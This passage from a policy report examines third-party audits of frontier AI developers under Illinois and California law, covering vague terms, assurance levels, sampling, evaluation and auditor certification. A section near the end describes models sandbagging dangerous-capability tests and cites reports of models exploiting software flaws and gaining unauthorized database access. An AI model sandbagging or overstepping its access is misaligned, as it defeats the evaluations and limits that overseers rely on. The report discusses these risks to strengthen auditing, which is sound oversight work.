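| "unreasonable catastrophic risk" | Nobody can tell whether a 0.1 percent chance of disaster is reasonable | No; the Act doesn't ban the release of a risky model | No |
| "severe emotional distress" | One child may find upsetting what another doesn't | No; the Act has no child safety duties | No |
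| "no meaningful human oversight" | It is unclear how often a human must check the AI's decisions | Yes, in the definition of catastrophic risk | Partly |
| "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | No such standards exist for frontier AI safety | Yes | Yes, though it concerns the audit's method |
| "demonstrated competence" | Nobody certifies or licenses the auditors | Yes | Yes, though it concerns the choice of auditor |

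The two terms missing from the Act were also absent from the duties that the Senate had already approved when NetChoice testified. Both terms appear in a separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which would have banned developers from using or releasing a frontier model that posed unreasonable catastrophic risk. The last recorded action on *SB3261*, the Senate bill of that name, sent it to a panel on AI and social media in February 2026. NetChoice may have carried its criticisms over from one bill to the other.

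The Act uses "meaningful human oversight" to help define which disasters count as catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require developers to provide that oversight, so auditors don't have to certify it. A billion-dollar cyberattack by a model acting alone would count as a catastrophic risk, while one that a human closely directed would not count on that ground. Two auditors might disagree about whether a company's risk assessment should have covered borderline cases, such as an employee who approves an AI agent's actions in batches without reading them. A framework could settle this by explaining how the company classifies such cases.

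NetChoice overlooked some vague words that really are in the Act. A developer's framework must describe how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but nothing in the Act indicates how much use is extensive. The Act better handles the term "substantially modified", which determines when a model needs a new transparency report, by making the developer explain in its framework how it decides. Legislators could have done the same for "extensively".

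The standard for reporting failures also became looser as the bill advanced. The first full text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of May 11, would have required auditors to report "any identified instances of noncompliance". The version the Senate passed required them to report only "material deviations" and whether the developer had "substantially complied". Financial auditors also disregard trivial errors, but in accounting the size of an error is a reasonable guide to its importance. A developer that skipped the pathogen test on one of fifty releases would have complied 98 percent of the time, even though the untested model could be the dangerous one.

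NetChoice's general claim is therefore wrong. Auditors routinely work with words like "material", and the PCAOB accepts that practitioners won't always reach the same conclusion. The audits could still be just for show if developers write frameworks that commit them to almost nothing, but that problem has little to do with undefined terms in the statute.

### The reward for promising little

A developer that breaks a precise promise risks an embarrassing audit finding and a penalty. It can avoid both by making vague promises, and may well look better in the audit report as a result. This incentive to be vague exists wherever a company must follow its own published framework, but a yearly audit strengthens it because someone will be looking for breaches.

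The Act's required contents are a partial safeguard, because a company can't leave out subjects such as biological risk thresholds or the security of its model weights. But it only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and a few sentences might be enough. The separate Illinois bill would have required developers to describe their plans "in detail" and to write them so that, if successfully implemented, they would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk. NetChoice fairly objected that auditors would struggle with "unreasonable". Without some rule of this kind, however, the Act doesn't require a framework to be any good. That makes compliance easier to audit, but it also makes a clean report less meaningful.

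Publishing frameworks helps because rivals, journalists and researchers can compare them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a tracker that graded leading developers on the safety commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Anthropic received a B minus and the others a C or worse. A company that later weakens its framework must also explain the change publicly. But a company whose framework was vague from the start never needs to weaken it, and a bad grade has no legal effect.

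The ban on false statements works best against exaggerated claims. If a company claims that its filters stop nearly all dangerous requests while its own tests show otherwise, an auditor can report a breach. The ban does little to constrain a company that makes few or modest claims.

Auditors could do more than any of these provisions. If they followed the accountants' rule and refused to assess vague commitments, a developer with a vague framework might be unable to obtain an audit, and not having one carries the same maximum penalty as breaking the framework. But the developer chooses the auditor and can look for a less demanding one. Illinois could reduce this problem at little cost by requiring every audit report to list the framework's commitments and mark those too vague to check. Readers could then see if a clean report covered only, say, six of forty commitments.

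### The candidate standards

An outside standard would remove the company's control over what it is audited against. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the working group that Governor Newsom convened, recommended publication duties "informed by clear standards developed by policymakers". State legislators have since enacted the publication duties but not the standards. Several existing documents could supply part of those standards.

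The best-known framework in the United States is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It is voluntary and has four functions: govern (assign responsibility for risks), map (work out where they arise), measure (choose ways to measure them) and manage (act on the results). NIST lets each organization decide how much risk to accept. It advises organizations to stop development when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks, but gives no threshold for when to stop. NIST is now revising the framework, partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but those deletions would not help an auditor judge a pathogen threshold.

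ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, has a practical advantage because outside firms already certify companies against it. An auditor could use it to check whether the developer has a release procedure, a person in charge of it and a way to correct mistakes. That would help with the Illinois assessment of internal controls. But to make the standard suitable for frontier safety, a standards body would have to specify which dangerous capabilities to test for and which safeguards each one requires.

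The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a frontier safety standard. Signing is voluntary, but signatories commit to a safety framework, risk assessments, mitigations, security measures and incident reports. CSIS found that the code covers the catastrophic risks in American state laws and adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Some duties are quite specific, such as reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Signatories must also use outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts. Because such experts are scarce, many signatories could use the second exception.

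The Code's main gap is again the threshold. Like most of the rules CSIS compared, it has companies define their own risk levels. An auditor could check that a signatory had defined how much help with a pathogen is unacceptable, but the Code doesn't set that limit. A signatory could write its Code commitments into its Illinois framework, and an Illinois auditor could then check them. Few developers are likely to volunteer, since they would risk an Illinois penalty for breaking their European commitments.

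Federal agencies have started to publish narrower guidance. In October 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the NSA and CISA. President Trump had ordered agencies in September to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the center's own name now includes the new term, but Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that legal definitions have not changed for now. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents do not act as intended or authorized, such as preserving evidence and strengthening containment before restarting an agent. An auditor could use it to assess the parts of a framework that deal with incidents and internal use, but it does not cover biological weapons or the decision to release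 a model. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists remaining work on incidents, including an update of NIST's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and possible new resources for model developers.

An auditor assessing whether a company has met its duty to protect unreleased model weights might use NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, a preliminary draft. It recommends cybersecurity outcomes, assigns each one of three priority levels and points to documents that explain how to achieve them, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. A safety standard would also have to specify how capable an attacker the defenses must withstand, since a lone criminal is much easier to stop than a foreign intelligence service.

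*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST also has a new platform that grades models' performance in selected areas. Auditors could use these grades as evidence, but the grades become criteria only when somebody decides which ones are unacceptable. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that leading technology executives have signed a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Illinois doesn't require developers to follow it, but a developer that adopted it in its own published framework would have to.

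### What a standards body would still have to write

For the pathogen promise alone, a standards body would have to settle:

- how much help to a novice is too much
- which test measures that help, how long the testers get, and whether the filters are switched off while they work
- how often the filters may fail, and against how determined an attacker
- how much further training makes a model new enough to need another test
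- who may approve an exception, and how soon the body must review its own numbers

It would then need similar answers for cyberattacks, loss of control and the theft of model weights. California's abandoned standards commission would have had to do much of this work.

Some of these questions may not be answerable yet. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, and a body that set a pathogen threshold today could easily choose the wrong one. But it could start with a standard for how companies write their commitments. Each commitment would have to name the models it covers, the test, the threshold, what happens when a model crosses it, who decides, and what records the company keeps. A company could still choose a lax threshold, but an auditor could check the company against it, and anyone could compare it with other companies' thresholds.

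## Setting the method and the level of assurance

Even if a developer's framework contained only precise promises, its auditor would still have to decide how many of the year's releases to examine, which records to trust, and how sure to be before signing. Illinois leaves these decisions to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements, which are little help in auditing a pathogen test. The phrase makes more sense if read as covering the accountants' attestation standards, which apply to reports on other subjects. These standards settle more of the method than the mandate's critics acknowledge, but they don't explain how to treat a test result from an AI model.

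### The standards accountants already have

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) arranges its attestation standards in layers, as Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) explains. One section applies to every job. Some sections set how much work the accountant must do, and others add rules for particular subjects, including compliance. The AICPA built its general sections on ISAE 3000, an international standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

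Both offer two levels of confidence. Under IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an auditor who gives *reasonable assurance* reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion. An auditor who gives *limited assurance* accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything suggested a material error. For the promise to run a pathogen test before every release, the conclusions might read:

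- **Reasonable assurance:** "In our opinion, the developer tested every new model before release, in all material respects."
- **Limited assurance:** "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the developer released a model without testing it."

The two sentences sound alike, but the limited conclusion may rest on far less work. In the United States, an "examination" gives reasonable assurance, the same level as an audit of financial statements, and a "review" gives limited assurance. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026), both use the same kinds of evidence, but a review needs less of it. Interviews alone aren't enough even for a review, but under the proposed revisions a reviewer wouldn't have to obtain evidence that the company's information is accurate and complete. A reviewer could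 therefore accept the safety team's list of releases without learning that the team had left one out.

Limited assurance also covers a wide range, which the AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, describes as running from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance. The auditor must therefore summarize the work behind the conclusion.

The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level of assurance. The auditor must describe whether the developer "has substantially complied", which fits a positive opinion better than a statement that the auditor found no evidence of noncompliance. But a developer could buy a review, which provides only the weaker statement, and argue that the Act allows it. Legislators could prevent this by adding the words "with reasonable assurance".

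### How far these standards answer the critics

NetChoice told Illinois legislators that no auditing standards exist for frontier AI safety. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that ISAE 3000 already supplies most of what the field needs, including rules on independence, evidence and reporting. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells AI audits and would benefit if legislators agreed, but the argument has a precedent in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation algorithms. The European Commission modeled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance.

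According to Brown, the large accounting firms handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had documented its systems and followed its own policies. They struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved, because few criteria existed and each firm had to invent its own. This experience is encouraging for the Illinois audit, since much of it concerns procedure. For example, an auditor can use ordinary attestation methods to check whether an executive signed before a release.

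Auditors who aren't accountants can use ISAE 3000 too, but only if they follow ethical and quality control rules at least as demanding as those that bind accountants. A new firm of five safety researchers would have to put such rules in place before it could truthfully claim to follow the standard.

An accountant who follows the American standards' section on compliance would need the developer to assess its own compliance and sign the result, which Illinois legislators may not have expected. The AICPA does allow "direct" examinations, in which the client doesn't have to assess itself or sign a written claim (CPA Practice Advisor, 2020). But accountants can't use this option for subjects that have their own section, as compliance does. The Act doesn't require a signed statement, but it forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them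 reasonably and in good faith. Having to sign would therefore give the developer a reason to check its records carefully before the auditor arrived.

### What AI auditors still lack

Sustainability reporting has a more complete set of rules. Accountants used ISAE 3000 to provide assurance on it for years before the IAASB wrote a dedicated standard, ISSA 5000. According to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), ISSA 5000 replaces ISAE 3000 in that field for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. The AICPA has proposed its own sustainability sections, which would take effect in June 2029. None of its existing or proposed subject sections covers AI. If the AICPA started one now and moved at a similar pace, Illinois would probably complete several rounds of audits before the section was ready.

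Other groups have published partial substitutes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* gives auditors steps to follow, such as identifying who approved a policy, checking staff training logs and looking up the date of the last review. These steps would help with the Illinois assessment of internal controls, but not with a pathogen threshold.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer interview questions, a scoring rubric and a report template that borrows from accounting. They tried these on a tool that labels business documents and another that allocates housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The trials revealed specific problems in both systems, but neither resembles a frontier model.

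Groups that test frontier models have also begun to write standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and lets them choose their own methods. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments including the United States, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which gives guidance to outside evaluators. Both documents concern evaluations, and neither specifies how much evidence an auditor needs to conclude that a company kept its promises for a year.

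### Four levels for frontier AI

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level adds to the access and evidence of the one below. The costs are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Main evidence | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through its programming interface, with filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; company statements, largely on trust | A three-week test found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
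| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff from several teams | Repeats of some company tests; decision records and interviews; a check that customers use the model the auditor tested | The company's tests hold up, and it followed its release rule for this model | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
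| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Continuous monitoring; a full account of computing use | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring tools or hardware; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs and unannounced site visits | Hardware checks by several independent teams | The company complied, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

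The Illinois audit needs something close to AAL-2, because it concerns the conduct of a whole company. Brundage and colleagues concede that an AAL-1 audit, which covers one system, reveals little about the rest of the company and wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields. An AAL-2 auditor could check the promise about the pathogen test directly. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardizing methods. But the Illinois access clause covers "materials", so a developer might refuse to provide the interviews and model access that AAL-2 requires.

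Cost is another obstacle. An AAL-2 audit could cost as much as the maximum Illinois penalty for a first failure to obtain any audit. Any company large enough to need an audit can afford that, but the Act gives it little financial reason to choose an AAL-2 audit over a weaker one. A developer that buys a document review for a third of the price can also publish a signed report, and most readers won't notice the difference.

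### Scope and access

Suppose the developer reports making 60 safety decisions during the year. Some approved the release of a model, others approved its use inside the company, and a few allowed exceptions to the rules. The auditor first checks whether the count of 60 is correct.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's findings about one product may not hold for the whole company. The main chatbot may have strong filters while a version built for one large customer has weak ones. An employee may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after testing. Anyone who steals the model weights can run the model without filters. The auditor therefore needs a list of all the company's models, including those used only internally, and should compare that list with records of computing use. The company should explain any large training run that doesn't match a model on the list.

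The auditor also needs to interview staff. A release form shows when the executive signed, but the engineer who shipped the model may remember that customers already had it by then. It is best to interview the executive and the engineer separately. The auditor should ask for the exact version of the model that customers received, and for a version without the filters, to see what the model could do if the filters failed.

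To prevent leaks, auditors can work on company premises or on monitored devices. Software can also let an outsider test a model without the company seeing the test or the outsider seeing the model's contents. Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute have tried such software, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

If the developer refuses access to something important and the auditor can't obtain enough evidence, the general standards require the auditor to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. Brundage and colleagues would go further by having auditors draw adverse inferences from an unjustified refusal. The AI safety researcher Buck, writing on the forum LessWrong, sees a drawback in this approach. When the website AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little, some people at Google DeepMind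 found the ratings less credible. It seems better to report the refusal prominently and give no conclusion on that item, because this still gives the developer a reason to cooperate and doesn't require the auditor to guess.

### Sampling

Suppose that 3 of the 60 decisions broke the rules, and the auditor examines 25, chosen at random. That leaves 35 unexamined. The auditor misses all three violations only if each of them is among those 35, and the chance of that is:

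35/60 × 34/59 × 33/58 ≈ 0.19

If three of 60 decisions broke the rules, an auditor who examined a random sample of 25 would find no violations about 19 percent of the time. To reduce that chance below 5 percent, the auditor would have to examine 38 decisions. If only one decision broke the rules, a sample of 25 would miss it 58 percent of the time, and the auditor would have to examine 57 decisions to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

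Sampling is much better at detecting widespread carelessness than a single violation. If 12 of the 60 decisions broke the rules, a sample of 25 would miss all of them less than once in a thousand audits. But it could still miss a single untested release, which may be the violation that matters most.

The auditor can partly solve this by examining all the decisions with the highest stakes. Suppose 12 of the 60 concern new models that are more capable than anything the company has released before. The auditor could examine all 12 and take a random sample of 13 from the other 48. But if all three violations were among those 48, the auditor would miss all three 38 percent of the time instead of 19. That is probably a good trade, provided the auditor, not the company, chooses which decisions count as highest-stakes.

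With only 60 decisions, two passes may be better. The auditor could first check the basic records for all 60, such as the dates of the test, the signature and the release, which might take a few minutes per decision. The auditor would then use the sample for slow work such as interviews and repeat tests. An auditing standard could require this without adding much work.

### Testing

Developers already have outsiders check their evaluations, and the Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to do it. Outsiders can rerun a test, examine whether it measures the right thing, or follow the company's reasoning from the results to its decision. Repeating the pathogen test with a new group of novices would be slow and expensive, so the auditor might instead have other biologists rescore the recorded attempts. They could also judge whether the test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general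 knowledge of microbiology. The auditor would check the company's reasoning for common mistakes, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

AI models can give different answers to the same request, a difficulty accountants rarely face. Brown notes that there is no settled rule for how many outputs an auditor needs. In the invented framework, the company promised that its filters would block at least 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests. A filter whose true failure rate is 1.3 percent would still pass that test about a quarter of the time, and one whose true rate is exactly 1 percent would fail it about 40 percent of the time. An auditor who repeats an honest test may get the opposite result. The framework should specify whether the company is promising a score on one test or a true failure rate, which would take many more requests to check.

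Buck criticizes *Frontier AI Auditing* for failing to distinguish producing facts, for example by testing a model, from analyzing evidence. Buck thinks the two take such different skills that one organization may not need to do both. The disagreement may be small in practice, because ISAE 3000 lets an auditor use outside experts, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole report. For example, an accounting firm could lead the Illinois audit and pay a testing laboratory to examine the pathogen results.

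### Judging how serious a deviation is

Suppose the auditor finds all three violations. In the first, the executive signed the day after the release. In the second, the company trained the model further after the pathogen test, so customers received an untested version. In the third, the filter team had already seen some of the dangerous requests. Illinois requires the auditor to report "material" deviations but does not explain what makes a deviation material.

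Accounting standards recognize that an error can matter for reasons other than its size, but no accepted rule applies this to AI safety. An auditor might reasonably ask:

- whether the deviation could have let a dangerous model reach customers
- whether a safeguard failed, or somebody chose to ignore it
- whether anyone senior knew at the time
- whether the same thing could easily happen again

The untested version looks like the worst of the three, but the late signature could be just as serious if the executive learned about the release only afterward. That would mean the company's approval process doesn't control its releases.

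An auditor who finds one violation in a random sample of 25 of the 60 decisions should examine more before calling it isolated, because at that rate the full set would contain two or three. If the company fixes the problem before the report comes out, the auditor should credit the repair but still describe the violation, because Illinois requires the audit to assess compliance with the law, and a later repair doesn't change whether the company complied at the time.

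### Reporting

Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and the reasoning behind them. It should also list anything the auditor left out and explain why, including any refusal of access. The company should be able to correct factual mistakes in the draft, and its objections should be recorded so that readers can see what changed. Illinois requires a description of the method but not of the level of assurance, so a good auditor should state that level too.

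Much of the evidence will be confidential. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, for reports whose conclusions depend on facts they don't state. An Illinois report might conclude that the filters work even though the developer has redacted every test result. Readers would then have to trust the auditor completely.

There is no agreed template to limit this. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says evaluators still debate how flexible report templates should be. It also describes a Canadian proposal for evaluators to be as open as possible about their purpose and methods while withholding hazardous data and ways around safeguards. An Illinois auditor could follow the proposal by publishing how many decisions it examined, how many violations it found and the size of each test, none of which would help an attacker.

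### When the test itself is weak evidence

An auditor can confirm that a company ran its pathogen test properly and still learn little about the danger, because the test may not measure it. The government network's July 2026 guidance addresses this problem by recommending that evaluators define exactly what they want to measure and justify how the test relates to the real world. It also recommends that they check whether the test questions were in the model's training data, compare automatic grades with human judgments, and try hard enough to bring out the model's full ability. An auditor could turn each recommendation into a question for the company.

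But the guidance covers only tests that software can grade automatically. It excludes attempts to break through safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person complete a task. The invented promise involves a study of that last kind, with novices and a pathogen, and then a test of the filters, so the guidance covers neither half. The network points to other documents on some of the excluded topics.

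Models may also recognize a test and behave differently. A model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, known as "sandbagging", could stay below a release threshold it would otherwise cross. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites METR's evaluation of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, in which METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". METR also lacked information it needed to interpret the results. More recent models may well be better at spotting tests, so this problem is unlikely to have gone away.

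At AAL-2, the auditor would look for sandbagging by examining the model's inner workings. A simpler check, which needs only usage logs, is to compare the model's performance in tests with its performance on similar tasks in ordinary use. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to train on an auditor's private tests. Even with these measures, a low score isn't conclusive. If the auditor can't rule out sandbagging, they should state in the report that the conclusion assumes the model performed as well as it could.

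Developers also use new models internally before they release them, sometimes on sensitive work such as writing code. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* notes that AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A model could do such things before its release. In Illinois, a transparency report is due only when the developer makes a model available to others. Until then, the state receives periodic summaries that the company writes itself.

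The auditor can still examine internal use, because the framework must cover it, but it is difficult to know which internal models exist. Computing records can reveal a large training run that the company forgot to mention, but an AAL-2 auditor sees only some of these records and can't rule out a hidden run. An Illinois auditor should therefore test the company's list of internal models and explain in the report how much the test covered.

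### How long an audit stays valid

Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months, and the auditor finishes auditing its 2028 conduct in March 2029. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report. By the time the report is public, customers may be using a model that didn't exist in 2028.

The audit's conclusion would still be true, because later releases don't change whether the company followed its rules in 2028. But most readers want to know whether the current model is safe, and an old report offers only indirect evidence about that. If the company kept its promises for four releases in a row, it will probably keep them for the fifth, as long as the same people run the same process. That inference becomes weak if the company has replaced its safety team or cut its testing time in half.

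Brundage and colleagues suggest different schedules for different subjects. An auditor could examine matters that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a short extra review. Software would monitor things that change daily, such as filter settings. The auditor would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, including the model version, and the conclusion would lapse when one of them changed.

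Extra reviews would cost more and occupy auditors who are already scarce. They could also delay releases or put auditors under pressure to finish before a launch date. There is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a review. If every small update did, auditing would be continuous, but a company could avoid a rule that covered only new model names by calling every release an update.

Illinois already has a possible trigger for a short review, which is when a developer's own framework treats a model as "substantially modified". Legislators could require the review then and limit it to whether the company tested the version it released, whether the results met its threshold, and whether the right person approved it in time. The developer would still control the definition, but the yearly auditor could check whether it had applied that definition consistently. The state could start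 with models that cross one of the developer's own danger thresholds, which would keep the number of extra reviews small.

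## Certifying auditors and keeping them independent

An auditor can sample a developer's releases correctly and still miss a badly designed pathogen test. In Illinois, the developer decides whether its auditor is competent enough to catch such a flaw. Many industries leave that decision to a chain of outside bodies. AI already has such a chain, but it assesses whether auditors can review how companies manage AI, which takes different skills from judging catastrophic risk.

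### How a certification chain works

In January 2025 Anthropic announced that Schellman, an American audit firm, had certified its AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. Customers can give the certificate some weight because the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditation body, had examined Schellman's ability to issue it. Accreditation bodies from other countries in turn examine ANAB under international agreements. Each link has its own standard:

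- **ISO/IEC 17011** covers accreditation bodies such as ANAB and its British equivalent, UKAS. They may not sell certification themselves. They review a certifier's documents, visit its offices and watch its auditors at work, then repeat the assessment in cycles of no more than five years.
- **ISO/IEC 17021-1** covers firms that certify management systems. The certifier audits a company in two stages, returns every year, and renews the certificate after three years only if the company passes again. The people who carried out the audit can't also decide whether to grant the certificate, and the certifier may not sell advice on building management systems.
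- **ISO/IEC 42006**, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifying AI management systems, including what the auditors must know about AI and how to work out the length of an audit.
- **ISO/IEC 17024** covers bodies that certify individual people. Such a body must analyze what the job involves, test candidates fairly on it, and make them renew their certificates.

Auditors at a certifier that meets ISO/IEC 42006 can check how a company organizes its AI work. At the developer that promised a pathogen test, they would ask whether the company had listed misuse as a risk, put someone in charge of it, recorded the test results and corrected its mistakes. They wouldn't need to know whether a novice could learn the laboratory techniques in the time the test allows, or how to tell if the model was hiding its abilities, so the company could pass with a test that any competent biologist would reject.

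An accreditation body could build a similar chain for frontier safety audits. The best starting point is probably another standard, ISO/IEC 17029, which covers organizations that verify other people's claims. Accreditation bodies already use it to accredit firms that check companies' greenhouse gas figures. But the standard has to be paired with a program that specifies which claims the firm will verify, what evidence it needs and what its staff must know. Until somebody writes that program for frontier AI, ANAB would have nothing specific to test an audit firm against.

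### Five ways to approve an auditor

A state can rely on such a chain or approve auditors itself. The table compares the main options.

| Approach | Entry test | Continuing checks | Discipline | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify individuals | An exam, often with required experience | Renewal every few years, usually with further training | The certifier can withdraw the certificate, but the person can usually keep working | Typically hundreds to a few thousand dollars per person, plus study |
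| Accredit firms | Assessors examine the firm's methods, staff and audits | Repeat assessments | The accreditation body can suspend or narrow its approval | Assessors' fees and staff time, which are a heavy burden for a small firm |
| License auditors | Exams and supervised work, as for accountants | Renewal and further training | A state board can end the right to practice | Years of training for each entrant, and a board to run |
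| Designate auditors (California's IVOs) | An agency judges the applicant's qualifications and proposed methods | A yearly report to the agency and the legislature | The agency can end the designation, but a registered auditor can keep working | No dollar estimate for an early version |
| Register auditors (California's AB 1405) | None; the auditor supplies information and pays a fee | The auditor must report material changes within 90 days | Removal ends the right to sell covered audits | $5 million to $10 million a year for the state, under an early version |

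California's register is easy to join, but from 2029 removal from it will have much the same effect as losing a license, because only listed auditors may sell covered audits. The agency will rely on complaints to find misconduct, and AB 1405 forbids auditors to stop their employees from making them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that TechNet and other trade groups opposed these whistleblower rules because federal and state law already protected employees. Some duplication seems worthwhile, because if a lead auditor ignored a bad test result, a junior colleague might be the only other person who knew.

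IVO designation is the only scheme in either state that could test an auditor's competence before the auditor starts work. Designation offers little beyond reputation, however, because under the text on GovBuddy a court can consider a suitable audit as evidence whether or not an IVO performed it. Engineers from AI companies will sit on the agency's working groups, so companies that might hire IVOs will also help decide who can become one. Those engineers know a great deal about testing models, but the agency should probably not let them dominate the discussion of independence.

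The California Board of Accountancy, which licenses the state's accountants, warned that the 2025 version of AB 1405 would probably lead to inconsistencies in who performed audits, how they did so and what the reports cost, and might create overlapping regulators. Legislators later let accountants follow their own profession's standards and left the board to investigate them. This reduces the overlap but keeps some of the inconsistency, since an accountant and a biologist could audit the same company under different rules.

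### The missing minimum qualifications

On August 24, 2026, California's legislators removed the proposed standards commission from SB 813. The next day, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, welcomed the change but still opposed the bill. It pointed out that an applicant for IVO status would not have to show:

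- a minimum amount of experience in assessing AI
- a record of successful work on similar assessments
- accreditation under a recognized scheme
- independent validation of its methods

The alliance also complained that the bill gave the agency no criteria for judging whether an applicant's tests were technically sound. It argued that California should not award a state designation without rigorous and consistent requirements, because the designation impresses customers and courts. Some supporters had also expected stricter requirements. Deb (2026), writing for the philanthropic organization Omidyar Network, had described a system in which "qualified, and accredited experts" would assess AI systems, but the enacted laws don't require accreditation.

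The criticism accurately describes the statute, but the agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria and could add all four requirements. Two of them would be hard to apply at first, because hardly anyone has a record of successful frontier safety audits and no accreditation body has a program for such audits. An experience requirement could work if it counted related fields, such as biosecurity or software security.

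The agency could immediately require applicants to use validated methods. An applicant might have to show that outside biologists had reviewed its pathogen test, or that two of its teams had reached the same conclusion from the same records. The agency could also give every applicant the same invented case file, with 60 release decisions and a few hidden violations, and count the violations each one finds, so that a new firm could pass the test without having had a client.

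The alliance would prefer California to rely on international standards and accreditation, and to require companies to assess the impact of their own high-risk AI systems. In an earlier letter, the Business Software Alliance (2025) also doubted that AI auditing would mature by 2027, the year AB 1405 was then due to take effect. Legislators have since moved the start to 2029. Impact assessments are useful, but they leave the company to judge itself, which is the problem audits are meant to solve.

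### What a register costs

California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running the program in the July 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The estimate included building and maintaining a website, managing the program and its data, handling complaints, and coordinating enforcement.

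If 20 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit of one frontier system costs $300,000 to $600,000. A small firm that did two of these audits a year at $400,000 each would spend 31 to 63 percent of its income on the fee. Many such firms would not register, and the fee for the others would rise. With 200 auditors, the fee would fall to $25,000 to $50,000, which is still a lot for a firm of five people.

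The actual fees could be much lower. The law caps them at the reasonable cost of running the program but sets no minimum, and the agency expected the state's general fund to pay part of that cost. More auditors may also have to register and share the program's cost, though handling them would cost more. The July 2025 version applied only to audits required by state statute, and no statute required one at the time. The enacted version covers any audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

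The state knew even less about what designation would cost. Under an early version of SB 813, the Department of Justice would have chosen the private bodies that certified AI models. The Senate's appropriations committee called the cost of this "unknown, potentially significant", according to a legislative analysis of the bill. Checking an applicant's methods takes experts, so each designation would probably cost more than adding a name to a register.

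A state could charge developers instead of auditors. If ten large developers split the $5 million to $10 million equally, each would pay at most $1 million. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of running its Act, and it could fund checks on auditors the same way without driving small audit firms out of the market.

### Whether it is too early to certify

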